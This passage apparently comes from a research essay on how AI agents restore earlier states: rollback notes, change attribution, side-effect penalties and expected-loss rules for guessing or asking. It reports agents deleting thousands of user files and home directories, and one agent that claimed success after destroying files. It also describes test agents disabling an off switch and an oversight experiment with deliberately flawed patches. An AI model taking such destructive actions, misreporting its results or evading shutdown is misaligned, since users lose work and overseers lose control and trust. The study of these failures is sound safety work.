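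The opposite mismatch can make an agent repeat an action. In tasks where the change was a new database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row a second time in 51% of runs when the history falsely showed a failure, compared with 4% when it correctly showed success. An agent could also send a payment twice if a rollback erased its memory of the payment but couldn't reverse the payment itself. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that guards against this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects.

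Yu and colleagues propose that an agent keep notes on four things after a rollback: the goal, general knowledge about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. The notes leave out all claims about the current state, which the agent must get from the restored environment. For the settings file, the agent should remember that the service won't start without a port, but forget that it has already added one. On a set of simulated science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, combining rollback with these notes succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 69.4% for rollback alone and 70.5% for the notes alone.

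### Telling its own changes from other people's

To undo only its own changes, an agent has to know which changes it made. Tools often keep an incomplete record of these. For example, Claude Code's file checkpoints cover changes the agent makes with its editing tools, but generally not those it makes by running commands. They also leave out edits by subagents, the helper agents it can start.

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the report to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent had been repairing software for analysing stock-options data, and the trouble began when it rebuilt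 a test environment.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The developer wanted the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

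The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files, but only 7,332 of them (about 13%) belonged to the old copy. The deletion also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Claude Code's checkpoints could not have recovered most of the files, because they don't cover deletions by a script.

The script treated everything it could reach through the copy's folder as part of the copy. It could have avoided the mistake by removing each junction without entering it, or by checking each file's real location before deleting it. Restoration tools need similar precautions. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding files in older versions of Claude Code could write to or delete files through links, while newer versions skip the links and report how many they skipped.

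Names can mislead an agent in the same way. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on several cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, which normally refers to the user's home folder, as a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent similarly mistook the user's home folder for its own temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

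Even a folder an agent created may contain someone else's work. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree, an extra working copy of a project. Claude Code can create a worktree for each task, and about 30 had built up over a few weeks. The agent removed all 29 active worktrees and every change Gaubert had not yet committed.

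A safer method is for the agent to log the real location and exact contents of each file it creates or changes. Before undoing a change, it can check that both still match. If either differs, the agent should assume that someone else has worked on the file and either use a merge or ask.

The settings file shows why such a log has to include who made each change. Comparing the 09:00 and noon versions reveals that one line was removed and another added, but not whether the same person made both changes. With a log of the 10:00 edit, the agent can attribute the missing port line to that edit and leave `retries = 3` alone. Without that log, it should still keep the new line, because the user can easily delete an unwanted line but may not know what a lost one contained.

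## Why side-effect penalties can discourage restoration

An agent that repairs the settings file should leave everything else as it was. One way to train this restraint is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it changes its surroundings. Because a repair is also a change, the penalty can discourage the agent from repairing anything, or give it a reason to undo the repair afterwards.

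### The penalty and its baseline

In the general form that Krakovna and colleagues give for such a penalty, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t) - \beta\, d(s_t; b_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task and $b_t$ is the baseline, the reference state against which the designer measures the agent's effects. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the charge, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

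Most designers choose one of three baselines.

| Baseline | Reference state |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action |

The starting-state baseline can cause interference, in which an agent blocks changes made by others. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, an agent crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a customer. The dish was there when the agent started, so the penalty rises if the customer eats it. To avoid this, the agent takes the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline prevents this interference because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

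The inaction baseline can cause offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects to return towards the baseline. In another test world, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it off.

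The stepwise baseline alone does not account for delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break even if the agent then does nothing. Designers therefore simulate what would happen after the agent's action and after inaction, and compare the two futures.

### Measuring the deviation

The simplest deviation measure counts how many features of the world differ from the baseline. Relative reachability instead looks at what the agent can still bring about. It averages the loss of reachability over all states $y$:

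$$d_{RR}(s; b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y} \max\big(R(b; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

Here $R$ is the discounted chance of getting from one state to another, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The maximum sets negative differences to zero, so the agent is penalized for losing options but not rewarded for gaining them.

Turner's attainable utility measure replaces single states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals the agent might have had:

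$$d_{AU}(s; b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|V_i(b) - V_i(s)\big|$$

$V_i(s)$ is the most reward the agent could get from state $s$ by pursuing auxiliary reward $i$. This measure uses the absolute difference, so it penalizes gains as well as losses. Either measure can use a truncated or an absolute difference.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents with each combination of baseline and measure, choosing the best weight for each. These are the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

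| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase off the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | Usually not |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes |

An agent with no penalty did fairly well in both worlds, so the penalties caused these faults. The clear exception was truncated relative reachability without discounting. It does not penalize taking a vase off a belt, because the agent can always put the vase back and so loses no options.

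A cruder measure, which considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline, failed another test regardless of which baseline it used. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. No push in the box world is strictly reversible, so every push received the maximum penalty, and the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved.

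### Mending a broken vase

None of these worlds contained anything to repair. The example below applies the same definitions to a repair, using numbers calculated by hand rather than taken from a published experiment.

A vase can be intact, broken or thrown away. The agent finds it broken and must mend it. Mending takes five steps, while breaking the vase or throwing it away takes one. Once thrown away, the vase cannot be recovered. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachability of each state is as follows.

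| From | To intact | To broken | To thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Broken | 0.59 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Thrown away | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the agent finishes mending the vase, the vase is still broken in all three baselines: the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted, and the state if it had done nothing instead of mending the vase (counted here as one long action). With the third, the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized only once, because the mended vase then becomes the default. With the other two, it is penalized at every step for as long as the vase stays intact.

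For attainable utility, we define one auxiliary reward per state. The agent receives 1 when it first reaches that state, so $V_i$ equals the state's reachability. Plain distance is 1 if the vase's condition differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Charge for throwing the vase away, one step | Charge for mending it, one step | Charge for a mended vase over ten steps, starting-state or inaction baseline |
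|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Absolute attainable utility | 0.56 | 0.17 | 1.70 |
| Truncated relative reachability | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Truncated relative reachability, no discount | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Plain distance penalizes mending the vase as much as throwing it away. Truncated relative reachability gives almost no penalty for mending it, because the agent loses only immediate access to a broken vase, which it could now produce in one step. If the designer ignores delay, that penalty disappears. Absolute attainable utility gives a penalty five times as large as truncated relative reachability does when delay counts, mostly because the agent has gained immediate access to an intact vase, which was five steps away before.

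Suppose mending the vase earns a single reward of 5 and the penalty has a weight of 1. With plain distance and the starting-state baseline, an agent that mends the vase and leaves it alone for ten steps gets 5 − 10 = −5, which is worse than doing nothing. If it mends the vase and breaks it again at the next step, it gets 5 − 1 = 4. A lower weight would make mending worthwhile but would not stop the agent from breaking the vase again, because each further step with an intact vase still adds to the penalty. The same is true of every row in the table except the last.

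Truncated, undiscounted relative reachability therefore looks like the best choice for repairs, but it can fail to prevent an agent from avoiding shutdown. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent could disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled it, while those also penalized for gaining options left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable change. Mending a vase and escaping shutdown both increase what the agent can do, so a rule based on gains alone can't encourage one and prevent the other.

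Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace this to a general weakness, which is that the penalty depends on the size of an effect and not on whether it is good or bad. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low weight risks releasing the toxic waste. They argue that the designer has to give the system some information about which effects are valuable, and that how to do this is still an open problem. Their argument agrees with Armstrong's conclusion about the bucket and the pool.

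### Baselines that start too late

The baseline is a problem for restoration whichever measure is used, because all three baselines begin when the agent does, and a restoration target usually depends on an earlier state. In the notation of the basic model, the agent starts in the present state $s_2$, after the damage, while the target depends on the original state $s_0$.

For the noon request, the starting-state baseline is the noon file. The penalty usefully discourages the agent from deleting `retries = 3`, but it equally discourages the agent from adding the missing port line. RLSP has a similar difficulty with damaged states.

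Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explained in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. That makes sense for an agent whose task isn't restoration, since it shouldn't be penalized for events it didn't cause. But when a user asks for a repair, the thing stays broken by default.

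A designer could use the restoration target as the baseline and penalize the agent for every difference from the undamaged file. This would encourage the repair, but the agent would have to know the target first, and the penalty would only duplicate the task's goal.

The inaction baseline does match the target when the agent itself caused the damage. Suppose the same agent has been running since nine o'clock and deleted the port line at ten. At noon, the inaction baseline is the file as it would be had the agent done nothing all morning. This is also the target under the counterfactual reading, so offsetting and restoration are the same here. Under the stepwise baseline, however, the missing line is the default from ten o'clock onwards, so plain distance penalizes the agent for putting the line back.

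### The dispute over offsetting

Turner held that an impact penalty should never give an agent a reason to make the world more like it was, or would have been, just to lower its measured impact. His stepwise baseline removes that incentive, and Krakovna and colleagues at first agreed that this was an advantage. They changed their view in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), which gives an example where people would want this kind of offsetting.

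An agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door, even if it intends to close it. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so closing the door would not reduce the penalty, and the agent leaves it open. With the inaction baseline, the agent compares the house with one where the door never opened, so it has a reason to close the door.

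Vika's post adds the example of a car that must drive along a straight road to its destination. After the car accelerates, doing nothing keeps it moving at the same speed, through a red light and into a pedestrian. The stepwise penalty for the collision applies when the car accelerates, and driving on adds no further penalty. Braking would probably add a penalty, because it departs from the default of doing nothing. Yet the agent should brake, which would partly undo its earlier acceleration.

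Krakovna distinguished these cases from the vase on the belt by asking whether the effect is part of the task's purpose. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it intact, so it shouldn't undo that. It opens the door only to get to the shop, so it should close the door again.

She proposes keeping the inaction baseline, which permits offsetting, and using the task reward to specify which effects to preserve. The designer would reward the agent at every step in which the vase is intact, rather than once for rescuing it. In the mending example, a reward of 1 per step would outweigh the absolute attainable utility penalty of 0.17, so the agent would leave the mended vase alone. Where such a reward is impractical, the designer could restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, so that the new baseline includes the mended vase.

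Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding an agent for every completed state. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore bad side effects of the completed state. Some tasks have no completed state because their rewards arrive gradually. Finally, an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

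The objection about missing completed states matters least for restoration, since a repair normally has a recognisable end. The others matter more. For example, an agent rewarded for every minute the settings file stayed restored would again have a reason to interfere, by blocking the colleague's next edit.

In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan raised another difficulty. People want a cure for cancer because of its consequences, such as longer lives, and no designer could list them all in a reward. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and said she had no good answer. She still thought the stepwise baseline was the wrong choice, because an agent that builds a power station should clean up the pollution from building it.

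Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone whatever the completed goal causes and could undo the other effects of its actions. In the settings file example, the restored port line lets the service start, which lets customers connect, and the agent should keep all of that. If it also made a temporary copy of the file and paused a monitoring program, it should delete the copy and restart the program. Lindner and colleagues describe how this could work for tasks with a definite goal state but do not settle how it would work for other tasks, and they conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

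The age of a change also matters. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of these methods, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider some short-term offsetting desirable, such as closing the door. But reversing something the agent did long ago could do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on it. This is again the problem of later work, which the inaction baseline ignores. If an agent moved a service to a new port a year ago and twenty other programs now use that port, the baseline still favours moving it back.

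Armstrong objected to the stepwise penalty for a different reason. It is time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent would accept a loss to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. It is penalised whenever a step changes how quickly it could reach a red button, which it does not want to press. The robot can reach the blue button with almost no penalty if it first bars itself from moving towards the red one for a while. Armstrong found that the other two baselines allow the same trick, so this is not a reason to prefer any of them. But it suggests that a capable agent might lower its penalty by changing which actions are available to it rather than which ones it takes. For instance, an agent repairing a file might disable some of its own tools and then be less able to correct a mistake.

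### Preserving future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also derives a penalty from the reason people mind side effects in the first place, which is that they may want to do something else in the same place later. Somebody may want to put flowers in the vase. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some state $i$. Leaving out constants, the extra reward in state $s$ is the average of

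$$V_i(s) = \gamma^{\,n_i(s)}$$

over all future tasks, where $n_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to reach state $i$.

This reward alone leads to interference, because sushi that somebody has eaten is no use for any later task. So the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, usually doing nothing, since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached its goal, and the value becomes

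$$V_i(s, b) = \gamma^{\,\max(n_i(s),\, n_i(b))}$$

If the reference agent can't complete a task, the real agent gains nothing by staying able to complete it. Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an interference incentive if, with the task reward removed, it could earn more than by following the baseline policy. They proved that their method never creates this incentive in a world without chance events. In such worlds, their method gives the same incentives as truncated relative reachability.

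Tests of the method used grid worlds, including a puzzle in which the agent may get boxes stuck while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
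| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These exact calculations ran out of memory when the puzzle had three coins. An agent using a neural-network approximation could handle that version, but it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

The broken vase example shows why preventing interference conflicts with encouraging repair. Without the reference agent, the average value of future tasks is 0.83 while the vase is broken and 0.93 once it is intact, so the agent would mend it without being asked. With the reference agent, which still has a broken vase, the value falls from 0.83 to 0.80 when the real agent mends its own. The filter that stops the agent from taking the customer's sushi therefore also removes its reason to mend the vase. In both cases, the agent would preserve or create an option that would not exist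 by default, and the formula does not include which option people want. That information has to come from a request to mend the vase, expressed through the task reward.

### Penalties for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation, not training. A few projects from 2026 use penalties to train agents or choose their actions, mainly in code repair.

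*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises a model for the number of lines it changes in a faulty program. This is a plain distance from the starting state, which looked like the worst choice for the vase. It works much better here because it applies only to repairs that pass the tests. A failed repair earns 0, while a successful one earns 1 minus a penalty that depends on how large its edit is compared with other successful attempts. The penalty also applies only once the model solves a given problem often enough. As long as the penalty stays below 1, the model can't gain by leaving the fault in place.

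A seven-billion-parameter model trained only to pass the tests fixed 90% of 164 faulty Python functions, but only 47% of its attempts were both correct and no larger than the reference repair. With the penalty, it fixed 91%, and 82% of its attempts met both conditions. *CROCODIL* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, which multiplies a score for similarity to the original code by a score for completing the task, so unchanged code that fails its task scores zero.

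*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) later found that penalising the size of an edit can still lead to fewer repairs. It trained three models on programs with a single faulty line and compared a reward for passing the tests, Ke and colleagues' penalty, and its own method, which checks which edited lines the repair needed. Each cell gives the share of programs repaired and the average number of lines edited.

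| Model | Tests only | Penalty on edit size | Check of needed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.1%, 13.8 lines | 53.3%, 3.7 lines | 55.3%, 3.0 lines |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.9%, 11.9 lines | 59.3%, 3.5 lines | 62.5%, 3.0 lines |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.3%, 7.9 lines | 77.3%, 2.7 lines | 79.3%, 2.6 lines |

The penalty on edit size lowered the success rate of the two smaller models but not of the largest. Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop to the weak correlation between an edit's size and its correctness, which was only about 0.13 before training. Their own method swaps each block of the model's edit into a known correct repair, runs the tests, and finds the smallest part of the block that still fixes the fault.

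This amounts to measuring from the restoration target instead of the damaged starting state. Zhan and colleagues could do this because they trained on programs with artificial faults, whose correct repairs were known. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, also deliberately damaged working programs so that each had a known smallest repair. An agent repairing a real file has no such reference, but it may keep the habits it learned in training. When Zhan and colleagues asked their smallest model to fix programs that were already correct, it left 48% unchanged after this training, compared with 31% before training and 19% after training on tests alone.

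Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty when the agent chooses an action, without retraining it. Their method adapts attainable utility by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from a panel of weaker models. It chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\big|$$

where $U$ is the main agent's own rating of action $a$, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is a cautious default action. The weight $\lambda$ rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a target the user sets.

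In a text adventure game, a 15% target reduced the rate of unethical behaviour from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's score. In software repair, the penalty reduced performance much more. For each fault, the agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The most thorough patch contained a deliberate security flaw about half the time, and the least thorough was the default. With a 5% target, the method let through flawed patches in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% when always choosing the most thorough patch and 12.0% when always choosing the default.

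Part of that loss comes from avoiding the flawed patches. But the penalty uses an absolute difference, so it penalizes a patch that the overseers think is much better than the default, just as it does one they think is worse. The guarantee also assumes that the default action is harmless. For a restoration task, the natural default is to do nothing, which leaves the service without its port.

For each of 201 office tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes the user has authorised and counts any others as collateral damage, without using a baseline state. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs made an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The tests used these counts only for evaluation, but the same rule could be a training penalty. An authorised repair would then incur no penalty, however far it moved the world from its starting state.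 For the noon request, the agent could add a port line but not delete `retries = 3`. However, somebody would have to write the list of authorised changes, and a request such as "put it back how it was" doesn't include one.

*GPT-5.3-Codex*, a safety document for one of OpenAI's coding products, reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained this model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This should help an agent keep a colleague's `retries` line. But if the user's own edit caused the damage, a model trained this way might hesitate to undo it even when the user asks.

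## Acting when the original state is uncertain

An agent is sometimes right to hesitate before undoing someone's edit, because it may not know what the original was. It can restore its best guess, restore only the parts it is sure of, ask somebody, or leave things alone. The choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The rule of least expected loss

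Let $L(a, s^*)$ be the loss if the agent takes action $a$ and the true target is $s^*$. The expected loss averages this over all the candidate targets, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar{L}(a) = \sum_{s^*} P(s^* \mid o)\, L(a, s^*)$$

The agent should take the action with the lowest value of $\bar{L}$.

In the database example, the agent used the traces to assign probabilities of 0.6 to port 5432, 0.3 to 5433 and 0.1 to 6432. Suppose the penalty is 10 for writing a wrong port, 4 for leaving the file without a port, and 1 for asking, which always produces the right answer. These penalties are invented, and only their ratios matter.

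| Action | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Write 5432 | 0.4 × 10 | 4 |
| Leave the file alone | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then write the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Save the present file, then write 5432 | 0.4 × 2 | 0.8 |

Asking is the best of the first three options. The last row assumes that keeping a copy of the old file lowers the penalty for a wrong guess to 2, because somebody can quickly restore the file and try another port. Guessing is then slightly better than asking.

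Without a copy, the agent should guess the port rather than ask only if it is more than 90% sure, but with a copy, 50% is enough. In the earlier case, where a clean-up tool had probably deleted a default value, the agent was 93% sure the port was 5432, so guessing immediately would have an expected loss of about 0.7 even without a copy.

The best guess is the one with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most probable original. Programs tend to try 5432 by default, so a wrong 5432 might let some of them connect to the wrong database, while a wrong 5433 would probably just make connections fail. Suppose the loss is 15 for a wrong 5432 and 5 for a wrong 5433 or 6432. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 15 = 6 for writing 5432 and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for writing 5433. If the agent can't ask anyone, it should write 5433, even though that port is only half as likely to be right as 5432.

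When a file has lost several lines, the agent can often treat each one separately. It might copy one line from a log, guess a second because a mistake there would be harmless, and ask about a third. This works if the total harm from mistakes is the sum of the harm from each one, but not if the lines depend on each other, as a port and a network address do when both have to match the same server.

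### Saving the damaged state first

In the table, saving a copy of the damaged file cuts the expected loss of a guess from 4 to 0.8. Copying a small file takes almost no time or storage, so the agent should do it before deciding what to restore. The damaged file also contains the later work and some of the traces, which a better-informed repair might need.

The backup copy has to be stored where the agent's next mistake can't destroy it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev lost a database with two and a half years of a website's records, along with its recovery snapshots, while moving another site onto the same infrastructure.

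Restoring a copy of the settings file also doesn't undo effects elsewhere. If the lost port was 5433 and the agent writes 5432, the restarted database could take over the port of the second server on the machine. Programs meant to use the second server might then write to the wrong database, and restoring the old file would not move those records.

Trying out a guess can destroy evidence too. PostgreSQL reads its port setting only when it starts, so a database that has been running since before the line disappeared is still using the original port. The agent could find the number with one command. If it instead writes 5432 and restarts the database to test the guess, that evidence is lost, and a copy of the settings file won't bring it back. Similarly, the contents of deleted files often stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and saving a large backup to the same disk may do that.

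The low penalty of 2 for a wrong port also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If the penalty is 10 when nobody notices, guessing beats asking only if somebody would notice a wrong port at least 94% of the time. Somebody will probably notice within minutes if a database refuses connections, but may not notice a wrong timeout, as the mistyped 300 in the settings file shows.

Finally, the agent's probabilities can be wrong. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, an essay on what should happen after an agent's mistake, describes a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, who asked it to rename a folder and move the files into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent took it to have succeeded. It moved each file to a place that didn't exist, which deleted them one by one, then found the original folder empty and reported success. When the user asked it to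 reverse the operation, it still believed that the files were in a folder that had never existed. (The account comes from the user, whose post has since disappeared.)

An agent in that position would give the wrong state a probability near 1, so it would go ahead if it followed the expected-loss rule. Vanlightly would not want such an agent to attempt a repair, because the error that caused the damage also undermines its ability to fix it. Vanlightly suggests that effective recovery may need people or separate systems. At a minimum, the agent should check the disk before it acts again.

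### Choosing what to ask

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does. The value of information measures this as the reduction in expected loss:

$$\text{VOI}(q) = \min_a \bar{L}(a) \;-\; E_{\text{answer}}\Big[\min_a \bar{L}(a \mid \text{answer})\Big]$$

The first term is the lowest loss the agent can expect without asking. The second is the lowest loss it can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The agent should ask only if the difference exceeds the loss that asking itself causes. For the database port, with no saved copy, four possible questions compare as follows.

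| Question | Expected loss after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What was the port? | 0 | 4 |
| Was it 5432? | 1 | 3 |
| Was it 6432? | 3 | 1 |
| Shall I put the port line back? | 4 | 0 |

If the answer to the second question is no, 5433 becomes 75% likely, and the agent writes that port. It is then wrong only if the port was 6432, which has a probability of 0.1 overall, so the remaining loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

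The agent may have to ask the last question if it needs permission, but the answer won't help it work out which number to write. If it asks only this question, it uses up some of the user's patience and still has to guess.

Once the agent has saved the file, it stands to lose only 0.8 by guessing, so the best question is worth only 0.8 and no longer justifies the penalty of 1 for asking it. Saving the damaged state therefore makes many questions unnecessary.

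The user may not know the answer. If there is no saved copy, and a user who doesn't remember the port says so, asking still has a lower expected loss than guessing as long as the user has more than a 25% chance of knowing. But the user who made the noon request may never have looked at the port, whereas the colleague who edited the file at 11:00 probably has. The agent should also check the machine before it asks anyone, since running commands is less of a burden than interrupting people.

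### Asking about side effects

An agent may also be unsure what it is allowed to change on the way to the target. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies how such an agent should choose its questions to the user. It divides features into free ones, which the agent knows it may change; locked ones, which it must not change; and unknown ones. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

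In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door and perhaps moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot works out the best plan for each combination of permissions the user might give. If none of these plans would change a feature, the robot doesn't ask about it, which rules out questions about one box and one door.

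The robot can ask only one question, covering at most $k$ features. Let $u(Q, C)$ be the value of the best permitted plan if the robot asks about the features in $Q$, and the user would in fact allow changes to those in $C$. The maximum regret of a question is the most the robot could lose by not having asked a better one:

$$MR(Q) = \max_{Q',\, C} \big(u(Q', C) - u(Q, C)\big)$$

The robot asks the question for which this worst case is smallest.

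Suppose the carpet route takes 2 minutes, the door route takes 5, and a route the robot knows to be safe takes 9. The robot can ask the user about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door. The robot then takes 9 minutes instead of 5, a regret of 4. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids the door but would have allowed the carpet, a regret of 7. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, because that gives the smaller worst-case regret.

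This method needs no probabilities, which is useful when the agent knows little about the user. An agent that has reasonable probabilities should use them, because this method can waste a question. For example, if the user is 5% likely to allow the carpet and 95% likely to allow the door, asking about the carpet saves 0.35 minutes on average, while asking about the door saves 3.8.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 random grid worlds with ten carpets each. It always found the question with the smallest maximum regret, and it was much faster than an exhaustive search. A simpler greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about very few features. The algorithm's advantage over the greedy method was greatest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

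They also consider "revertible" features, which the agent may change temporarily if it puts them back before it finishes. For example, a user might let the robot open a door as long as it closes it afterwards. In their tests, the greedy method used both of its questions on one door, in case the user would let the robot leave it open. The new method asked once about the door and once about the carpet, because closing a door takes only one more step. An agent repairing a settings file could likewise offer to restart any program it has to stop, and the user would probably agree to that more readily than to leaving the program off.

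The 2018 method starts from a plan the agent already knows to be safe, but often the agent has no such plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) try to minimize the number of questions the agent must ask to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. In their example, two routes share one obstacle, and each also has one of its own.

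The same structure could arise with the settings file. Suppose the agent can get the lost port from a backup server or from a colleague's laptop, and must restart the service either way. The chance of permission is 50% for the restart and 60% for each of the other two. If the agent starts with the plan most likely to succeed and asks about the backup server, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it asks about the restart first, it needs 1.7, because a refusal immediately rules out both plans.

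The order changes if permission is 90% likely for the restart but only 10% likely for each of the backup server and the laptop. The agent should then ask about the backup server and the laptop first, because if both are refused, neither plan will work. This takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if the agent starts with the restart. If no safe plan exists, the agent stops and tells the user.

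Both methods assume that the user's permissions are independent of one another and that the agent has a complete model of what its actions do. An agent can't ask about a side effect missing from its model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents unaware of their side effects, such as a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. It proposes that such an agent learn from the user's feedback, or that somebody change the surroundings to make the harm less likely. Feedback generally comes after at least one mistake, which is a serious drawback when the mistake is permanent.

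### The cost of too many questions

Zhang and colleagues (2018) reject asking about everything as "unbearably tedious to the user", although it would let an agent avoid most of these calculations. People who receive many requests may also start approving them without reading, which would remove the protection that asking is meant to provide.

Suppose a settings file has lost ten lines, and the agent is 95% sure of each. If a wrong line counts as a loss of 10 and a question as a loss of 1, guessing a line has an expected loss of 0.5, so asking about each line separately isn't worthwhile. But guessing all ten has an expected loss of 5, and the chance that every guess is right is only about 60%. The agent could instead show the user all ten guesses in one list. If reading the list counts as a loss of 2 and the user corrects any mistakes, this is better than either guessing or asking ten separate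 questions.

An agent also needs to know when to stop asking questions. In Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), the program keeps asking about the user's preferences until its maximum regret, the most it could lose by acting on what it knows, falls to an acceptable level. Since this check takes a lot of computing, they suggest making it only after every few questions.

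If the user is away, the agent can save the damaged state, restore the parts it is sure of, and send its question about the rest. But if waiting for an answer would cause more harm, as when a service is printing wrong bills every minute, it may be better to make a reversible guess or stop the service.

### Admitting what is unknown

An agent that guesses the database port could write "I restored the port line, but I found no record of the number. 5432 is my best guess, and I'm about 60% confident in it." A wrong guess does little harm only if somebody catches it, and labelling the guess makes that more likely. If the file format allows comments, the agent can also label the guess beside the line, where people who never saw its message will find it.

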